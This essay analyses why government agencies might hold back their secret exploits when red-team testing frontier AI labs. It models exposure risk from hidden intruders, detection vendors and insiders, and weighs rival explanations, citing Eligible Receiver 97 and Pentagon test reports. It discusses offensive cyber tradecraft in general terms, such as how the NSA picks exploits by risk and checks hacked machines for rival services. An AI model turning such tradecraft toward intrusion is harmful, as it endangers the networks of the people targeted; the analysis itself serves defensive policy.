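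Pesoli and colleagues argue that cheap AI-found bugs will not bring these prices down to the cost of running a model. A bug that crashes a program may not give an attacker any control. Even if it does, an exploit's developers have to make it reliable, combine it with other exploits and keep it from alerting the target. Buyers also pay for exclusivity. These are good reasons to doubt that an agency could replace its best exploit chain in an afternoon, though they apply less to a single exploit for a poorly defended server.

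The supply of flaws is unlikely to run out. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats undiscovered flaws as a pool that new code keeps refilling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that programmers add 100 flaws a year to a product and researchers find 10% of the pool each year. The pool settles at 1,000 flaws, and each goes undiscovered for an average of ten years. If AI raises the discovery rate to 50%, the pool shrinks to 200 flaws and the average falls to two years, but programmers still add 100 a year. An agency could keep replacing its exploits, but would have to do so five times as often.

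The time an agency spends without a working exploit may matter more than the price of a new one. Ablon advises attackers to hold a few flaws for each software package. Suppose an agency has two exploits for the same target, and each independently has a 90% chance of still working after a year. The chance of losing both within the year is 1%. If the agency loses one in a lab test, its chance of having none by the end of the year rises to 10%. A spare is therefore quite valuable even if the agency never uses it.

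Also, others may already know the secret. DeSombre Bernsen concludes that governments can almost never be sure that they alone have a capability, because middlemen may sell it to more than one buyer and researchers increasingly find the same flaws. If a rival already has an exploit, the agency loses less by exposing it, and the resulting fix protects the agency's own country.

### A formula for the chance of exposure

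A single formula can combine the routes by which a tool might escape:

P(exposure) = 1 − (1 − qo)(1 − e)(1 − i).

Here q is the chance that an intruder is in the lab, and o is the chance that an intruder who is there observes the tool. The chance of exposure through the detection vendor is e, and the chance through an insider is i. Each bracket is the chance that one route does not expose the tool, so their product is the chance that the tool stays secret.

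All the inputs are illustrative. Take q = 0.146, the roughly 15% chance of an intruder that remained after a clean search, with o = 0.3, e = 0.10 and i = 0.02. Then

P(exposure) = 1 − (0.956 × 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 0.157, or about 15.7%.

With no intruder, the result is still 11.8%. If there is a one-in-two chance of an intruder, and any intruder is certain to see the tool, the result rises to about 56%. These figures are higher than the earlier estimates of capture because they count any useful sighting, not only a copy that a rival can reuse.

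In the die example, a 15.7% risk of exposing an exploit with 90% persistence reduces its expected value by about 0.8, which is less than the gain from the least important operation. A 56% risk reduces it by about 3. With the uneven payoffs, which run from 1 to 32, even the 15.7% risk reduces it by about 3. An agency saving the exploit for a crisis could therefore refuse a test that an agency with more routine uses for it would accept.

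The routes are correlated, although the formula treats them as independent. If the lab's software detects the tool, the vendor may receive a copy and the lab's analysts will probably save one too. Suppose the software detects it in one test out of five. In those tests, the vendor route has a 42% chance of exposing the tool and the insider route has an 8% chance. In the other tests, the chances are 2% and 0.5%. The averages are still 10% and 2%, and the chance of exposure through at least one of the two routes falls only slightly, from 11.8% to 11.3%. But the chance of exposure through both more than triples, from 0.2% to about 0.7%.

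A foreign service could combine the routes too, for example by recruiting an analyst to get what its implant cannot reach. Exposure through one route can also limit the harm from another, since a rival's stolen copy soon loses most of its value if the vendor gets the flaw fixed.

The routes also do very different amounts of harm, since a vendor will probably help get the flaw fixed and a hidden intruder will not. The harm figures in the table are invented. The insider's figure falls between the vendor's and the intruder's because an insider might sell the exploit or only mention it to a colleague.

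| Route | Chance of exposure | Harm if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden intruder | 4.4% | $50 million | $2.2 million |
| Detection vendor | 10% | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| Insider | 2% | $30 million | $0.6 million |

The total expected loss is about $3.3 million. Exposure is most likely to come through the vendor, but the intruder accounts for two-thirds of the expected loss, so the precaution that most reduces the chance of exposure is not necessarily the one most worth paying for. An agreement with the vendor that cut the chance of exposure through it from 10% to 2% would lower the overall chance from 15.7% to 8.2%, but would reduce the expected loss by only $0.4 million. The search for intruders, which cut the chance of one from 30% to about 15%, lowered the overall chance of exposure by only four percentage points but reduced the expected loss by $2.3 million.

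### What the test could be worth

A successful test could put one of an agency's exploits at risk, but it could also prevent the theft of a model, and that theft could expose much of the agency's collection. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that Mythos had found more than 10,000 high-severity flaws by June 2026. A rival that stole the weights of such a model could run it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. The rival could use it to look for flaws to exploit and for those the agency was already exploiting in the rival's own networks.

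Preventing theft would not keep these abilities from a rival forever. The Next Web also reports that three Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers, which they could use to train cheaper imitations. Aspen Digital describes models with freely available weights as close to matching closed ones. Keeping a model's weights secret may therefore help for months rather than years, although those months could matter a great deal during a crisis.

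Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the theft of a lab's best model would do $10 billion of harm and has a 5% chance of happening in the coming year. A test with a secret exploit reveals a weakness, and the lab's repairs reduce that chance to 4.75%. The expected benefit is

0.0025 × $10 billion = $25 million.

This is more than seven times the expected loss of $3.3 million, so the test is worth the risk to the country as a whole. But if there is a 50% chance that an intruder is present, and the intruder is certain to see the tool, the expected loss rises to about $26 million and the test is no longer quite worth it.

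The comparison also changes if a disposable exploit would work nearly as well as a secret one. If the disposable exploit would have led the lab to make the same repairs nine times out of ten, the secret one adds only $2.5 million of benefit, which is less than the agency puts at risk by using it. The agency should then run the test without the secret exploit. The value of the whole test is a poor reason to use the agency's best tool, because most of that value may come from skilled people using ordinary tools.

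Using a secret exploit is most likely to be worth the risk when the target is something that disposable tools cannot test, such as a network device whose code is not public. The lab also has to be able to act on the result. If the only remedy is to replace equipment, and the lab cannot do that for two years, the test will not prevent a theft in the meantime, and an intruder may have learned from the test where the weakness is.

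The decision is much easier for an exploit that is about to lose its value. DeSombre Bernsen describes how the US government reviews the flaws it buys and decides whether to keep each one or tell the software's maker. An agency could use an exploit in a test of a lab shortly before reporting the flaw. The lab would face a real zero-day, and the agency would risk only a few weeks of further use. The agency would still have to use a new implant and unfamiliar working methods, and check that no current operation depended on the exploit. It should also report the flaw on time whatever happened in the test, because an intruder might have a copy of the exploit.

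## Whether this risk alone explains withheld capabilities

One agency might keep an exploit out of a lab test because a hidden intruder could capture it, and another because it has nobody free to run it. The lab would get the same weaker test from both, and perhaps no explanation. Discussions of the risk from hidden intruders can easily confuse three claims:

- The risk is a reason to withhold a tool. It counts against using the tool, but something else may outweigh it.
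- The risk is sufficient. It would justify withholding the tool even if the agency had no other reason to.
- The risk is the actual reason. The agency withholds the tool because of it, and would bring the tool if the risk went away.

There is good evidence that the risk is real. Chinese groups have reused NSA-linked tools, and the NSA's Territorial Dispute scripts show that it checks the machines it hacks for other intelligence services. Whether the risk is reason enough to withhold a tool depends on the tool and on what the test could achieve. There is very little public evidence that this risk is officials' actual reason for withholding tools.

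The risk of capture could be reason enough for an agency to withhold a tool without being the actual reason. For example, if an agency's lawyers have ruled out any attack on a lab's cloud provider, the agency will withhold its cloud exploit even if no foreign intruders are in the provider's network. Removing the risk would change nothing in that case. The risk can also be the actual reason without justifying the decision, if officials overestimate it and withhold a tool they should have used.

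### The case that the risk is sufficient

The strongest argument that this risk alone explains withheld capabilities is that one captured tool can end many operations, and the agency can never prove that the lab's network is free of intruders. In a 2016 talk on defending networks against people like him, Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's main hacking unit, advised his audience to "consider that you're already penetrated" (Fortune, 2016). The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, wrote in its 2022 assessments that years of its own tests supported the assumption that adversaries had breached the department's networks. This assumption is meant to guide the design of defences and doesn't estimate how often intruders are present. Still, an official who makes it about military networks is unlikely to trust a private company's network more.

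The agency should withhold a tool if the chance of capture is higher than

benefit of using the tool / harm if a rival captures it.

In the earlier illustration, a secret exploit added $2.5 million of benefit over a disposable one, and capture by a hidden intruder would do $50 million of harm. The risk from intruders alone therefore justifies withholding the exploit if the chance of capture is above 5%. Before a hunt, the chance that an intruder was present and saw the tool was 9%, well above that threshold. After a hunt that found no intruder, it was 4.4%, just below the threshold. The agency should still have withheld the exploit then, but only because the risks from the vendor and insiders added $1.1 million to the expected loss.

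The case is stronger for an implant that the agency uses widely. Suppose capture would end 20 operations worth $10 million each, and bringing the implant still adds $2.5 million of benefit. The threshold then falls to 1.25%. Hunters would have to find about 90% of intruders to get the risk below that, and they probably can't do so against a top-tier service. The risk from hidden intruders alone is enough to explain withholding such an implant.

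The agency's incentives strengthen the case, because the agency loses the tool while most of the benefit goes to the lab and the country. If officials give that benefit only a tenth of its real weight, the risk threshold for the $50 million exploit falls from 5% to 0.5%, and almost any lab looks too dangerous. The risk would then be enough to explain the agency's decision, but not to justify it.

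### Why agencies risk the same tools abroad

One objection is that agencies already use secret tools on rivals' networks, where the tools are more likely to be captured than in a friendly lab. If the risk of capture were enough to keep a tool out of a lab, it should also keep it off rivals' networks.

The NSA seems to weigh the risk against what it hopes to gain. Schneier (2013), in *The NSA's New Risk Analysis*, describes FOXACID, secret NSA servers that hack the computers of people the agency has tricked into visiting them. By the time a target arrives, the agency knows who the target is and how much the expected data is worth. The server then chooses an exploit automatically, based on the risks and benefits of the attack. dotTech's *Apparently, NSA saves zero-day exploits for high value targets only* quotes Schneier as saying that a high-value target might get a rare zero-day. If the target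 is technically sophisticated, the server might rate the chance of discovery as too great.

Suppose an attack on a foreign ministry has a 20% chance of exposing a $50 million exploit and would bring in intelligence worth $30 million. The expected loss is $10 million, so the attack is worthwhile. In a test at the lab, the expected loss from an intruder obtaining the exploit is only $2.2 million, but the agency gains no foreign intelligence, so it can consistently accept the larger risk and refuse the smaller one. A frontier lab is also the kind of technically sophisticated target against which FOXACID might withhold exploits.

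This answers the objection, but it also weakens the claim that the risk alone explains why the agency holds back. The risk is decisive only when the agency has little to gain. If a president told the NSA that protecting the labs mattered as much as spying abroad, the same risk might no longer be enough to make the agency withhold the exploit.

The test might also show the agency whether its tools work. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, covering fiscal year 2023, found that the Pentagon was developing most of its offensive cyber capabilities without formal operational testing and warned that some might not work when needed. A well-defended lab would be a useful place to try them, although an agency could get much of the same benefit from a private copy of a similar network.

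### Saving flaws for foreign missions

An agency may have few exploits to spare. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, a 2016 Columbia University paper, estimated that the number of zero-days the US government kept each year was "probably only single digits". If it kept nine a year and each lasted 6.9 years, the average in the RAND study, it would have about 62 at any time. Divided among phones, browsers, servers and network equipment, that might leave one or two for a particular product. If AI vulnerability discovery has cut the average life to two years, the total would be 18.

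An agency with so few exploits would want to save them for foreign targets even if no foreign service had ever entered a lab, because the lab's own analysts could find the flaw an exploit relies on and report it to the software's maker. Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, points out that every use also risks revealing the flaw to the target government. An agency has to take that risk to spy abroad, but it has little reason to add to it by using the exploit in a test of a domestic lab.

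The Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the review in which US agencies decide together whether to disclose or keep a flaw, formalises this preference. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. According to the Columbia paper, agencies had no process for sharing knowledge of flaws with each other until 2010. The NSA's director chose which flaws to keep by comparing the intelligence the agency would gain and lose.

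If a flaw survives this review, several agencies have agreed to keep it for a purpose. If testers then use it against a lab and the lab reports it, they have in effect reversed that decision, and the agency loses the exploit even if no intruder is present. This is especially likely when the lab's parent company makes the software. Google develops frontier models and also makes Chrome and Android, so a tester who attacks its lab with a Chrome exploit may reveal the flaw directly to the people who will fix it.

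The agencies already lose capabilities they value through disclosure. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quoted the remark that "we have given up some really exquisite capabilities" through the process. However, the process covers only flaws, so it can't explain why an agency would withhold an implant or a working method.

### Whether ordinary tools are enough

The agency may withhold its zero-days from these tests because it doesn't need them. In his 2016 talk, Joyce said that states don't rely mainly on zero-days and that other routes were "easier, less risky and quite often more productive". Motherboard's *NSA's Hacker-in-Chief* reports his example of an employee's home laptop on which children had downloaded games the night before. Hackers can also wait months for a company to briefly give a supplier remote access. Joyce reportedly said that the NSA knew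 of very few zero-days (Good Morning America).

If Joyce's explanation is complete, the agency is not withholding anything that would improve the test. But Joyce had reason to play down zero-days in public, since the NSA was facing criticism for keeping them. The risks he had in mind may also have included losing the exploit, which would make his explanation overlap partly with the risk of capture. He also said that well-run networks made his unit's job hard, so a lab that has fixed its ordinary weaknesses is the most likely to need a test with better tools.

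### Limits that apply to any tool

The danger of damaging working systems is one reason to restrict a test even if every tool in it were public. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* found that military commands remained cautious about simulated attacks that might disrupt their training, but continued to allow "controlled, low-impact effects". The office uses separate test ranges for threats that may be unsuitable for working networks.

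A lab has similar reasons for caution. Suppose an exploit crashes one server in a hundred, and testers run it on 200 servers in a training cluster. The chance of at least one crash is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

An unreliable exploit might crash the lab's systems and waste hours of computing time. An agency could therefore withhold it to protect the lab, even if no foreign intruder was watching.

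Legal limits on domestic activity may matter too. A lab can consent to attacks on its own systems, but not on those of its cloud provider or other suppliers. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reported in 2023 that limited access to commercial clouds had prevented independent tests of those holding the department's classified data, although the department's contracts and recent legislation required such tests. These limits explain why testers might leave a whole system alone much better than they explain why a team with permission to attack a server would use a weaker exploit on it.

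Skilled testers are also scarce. In its 2023 assessment, DOT&E said that Pentagon red teams had lost many experienced operators over several years, partly to better-paid private jobs, and that replacing them would take many years. The teams also lacked a steady supply of advanced tools. In an earlier report, DOT&E listed "limited toolsets", too little time on the network and unrealistic rules among the most frequent gaps in how the department imitated advanced attackers, according to Breaking Defense. In 2026, GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that staffing changes had left DOT&E with more work than its remaining staff could handle.

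These reports describe the Pentagon's red teams, not the units that hack foreign networks. *Cobalt Strike*, by Wray and Phipps (2024), two senior operators who work for DOT&E, is about a commercial attack tool that many red teams buy. If the government sent a lab a team that relied on such products, the test would lack the NSA's best exploits because the team never had them, even if nobody had decided to protect them from an intruder.

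### Clearances and relations with the lab

Secrecy limits attack tests even inside the Pentagon, where many of the people involved have clearances. DOT&E's 2023 assessment says that the high classification of intelligence about advanced adversaries keeps its teams from fully imitating those adversaries. Copying an unpublished Chinese technique in a lab could reveal that American intelligence had seen it, even if the testers used none of the agency's own tools.

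A poor relationship with a lab could make an agency even less willing to share its secrets. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute that began when the company sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Officials might reasonably hesitate to show secret tools to a company their own department calls a risk, and the company might hesitate to let them in. But the two sides still cooperate to some extent, since intelligence agencies used Anthropic's Mythos model this year to look for weaknesses in classified systems. The dispute also cannot explain restraint at other labs.

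### Eligible Receiver 97

The best-known case of an NSA team holding back in a test is Eligible Receiver 97, the 1997 exercise that Banerjee and Aarne cite as a precedent. Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018) describes how the team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban attackers trying to force a change in US policy. The team used off-the-shelf equipment and hacking tools commonly available on the internet to show that it could compromise civilian infrastructure networks, and it got far enough into the Pentagon's networks to seriously degrade military command and control.

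Keith Abernethy, who chose the team's targets, said that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that "we only played about 30% of what we could have". He may have meant 30% of the team's tools, of its planned attacks or of the targets it could have reached. Martelle doesn't say which, or mention any worry about foreign intruders.

Several other explanations fit the facts equally well. The team may have wanted to show what a modest attacker could do, which public tools would demonstrate more convincingly than secret ones. It may have avoided its strongest attacks to protect working military networks or to keep its methods from the defenders. It may also have won too quickly to need its strongest attacks. If each of these reasons would have led the team to choose public tools, the choice is not evidence for one over another.

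The official record does not settle whether this risk alone explains the withheld capabilities. Censors blanked out whole pages of *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, the Department of Defense's briefing slides on the exercise. Michael Sare, who led the NSA team, later used freedom of information requests to get more documents released. He said it was surprising that the government had not declassified everything after more than 20 years.

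The exercise shows that a restrained team can run a valuable test. The National Security Archive's *New documents demonstrate the multi-agency impact of Eligible Receiver 97-1 (ER97-1)* (2021) quotes a senior defence official who called it "the most interesting, informative, and challenging exercise we have seen" in a long time. The exercise also helped persuade the Pentagon to set up its first joint cyber command in December 1998. But the networks of 1997 were poorly defended. According to DOT&E's 2025 report, red teams are finding it harder to get into military networks and stay there. A well-defended lab might therefore learn much less from a test with public tools than the Pentagon did.

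### What each explanation predicts

If hidden intruders were the only reason for restraint, an agency should hold back less after a clean hunt. It should hold nothing back on an isolated copy of the network, which no intruder could watch. And it should use public tools freely, because a rival gains little by capturing them. Most of the rival explanations make at least one different prediction:

| Reason for restraint | After a clean hunt | On an isolated copy | With public tools |
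|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden intruders | Eases | Disappears | None |
| Saving flaws for foreign missions | No change | Eases if lab staff can't study the attack | None |
| Equities process | No change | Eases if lab staff can't study the attack | None |
| Legal limits | No change | Eases if the copy includes no supplier's systems | Continues |
| Damage to working systems | No change | Disappears | Continues |
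| Scarce operators | No change | No change | Continues |
| Uncleared recipients | No change | Eases if only cleared staff take part | None |
| Strained relations | No change | May ease | Continues |
| Ordinary tools are enough | No change | No change | None |

The clean hunt is the most informative of these tests, because only the hidden-intruder explanation predicts that restraint will ease. However, no public record compares the tools an agency planned to use before a hunt with those it used afterwards. The result could also mislead, because an agency worried only about intruders might still withhold some tools after a clean hunt. In the earlier illustration, a clean hunt moved the $50 million exploit from above its threshold to just below it, so such an agency should have started using it. The widely used implant stayed well above its threshold, so the agency could have kept withholding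 it.

Isolated copies offer slightly more public evidence, but it is harder to interpret. DOT&E's 2023 assessment lists 50 events, only one of them on a test range, and does not identify the tools used there. Even if the testers used every tool they had, they might have done so because they could not damage a working network, rather than because no rival was watching. The copy would also have to be clean, because a lab that duplicated its own servers might duplicate an intruder's implant too, and the implant could record the attack for someone to collect later.

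A refusal to use secret tools on a clean, isolated copy would be much more revealing. The agency could no longer cite the risk of an intruder in the lab's network or of damage to the lab's systems. It might still worry about lab staff, so the strongest version of this test would take place in the agency's own building with only its own people present. If the agency used its best exploits there but not on a copy at the lab, it would probably be protecting them from the lab's staff. If it didn't use them in either place, it might lack the operators or think ordinary tools were enough.

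The prediction about public tools is the easiest to check. The NSA team's behaviour in Eligible Receiver 97 fits it, but also fits most of the other explanations. The DOT&E reports are more informative, because they describe limits on time, rules and effects that apply whichever tools a team uses. Something other than hidden intruders therefore restricts government tests of military networks, and probably tests at labs too. This is strong evidence that intruders don't explain every weakness in such tests, but much weaker evidence about why an agency would withhold a particular exploit.

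Comparing labs could help separate the remaining explanations. If agencies withhold tools mainly because they fear intruders, they should hold back most at the lab with the weakest security. If the equities process is the main reason, they should hold back most at companies whose own software the testers would attack. If the main reason is strained relations, Anthropic would get the weakest test. No results from any lab are public.

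The agency could let a reviewer with the right clearance check its reasons without publishing them. Before a test, it could write down why it was leaving out each tool and what would change that decision. The reviewer could then see whether the agency included any of those tools after a search found no intruders, or when it tested an isolated copy of the developer's systems. The reasons would need to be recorded beforehand, because officials explaining their choices afterwards could give whichever reason sounded best.
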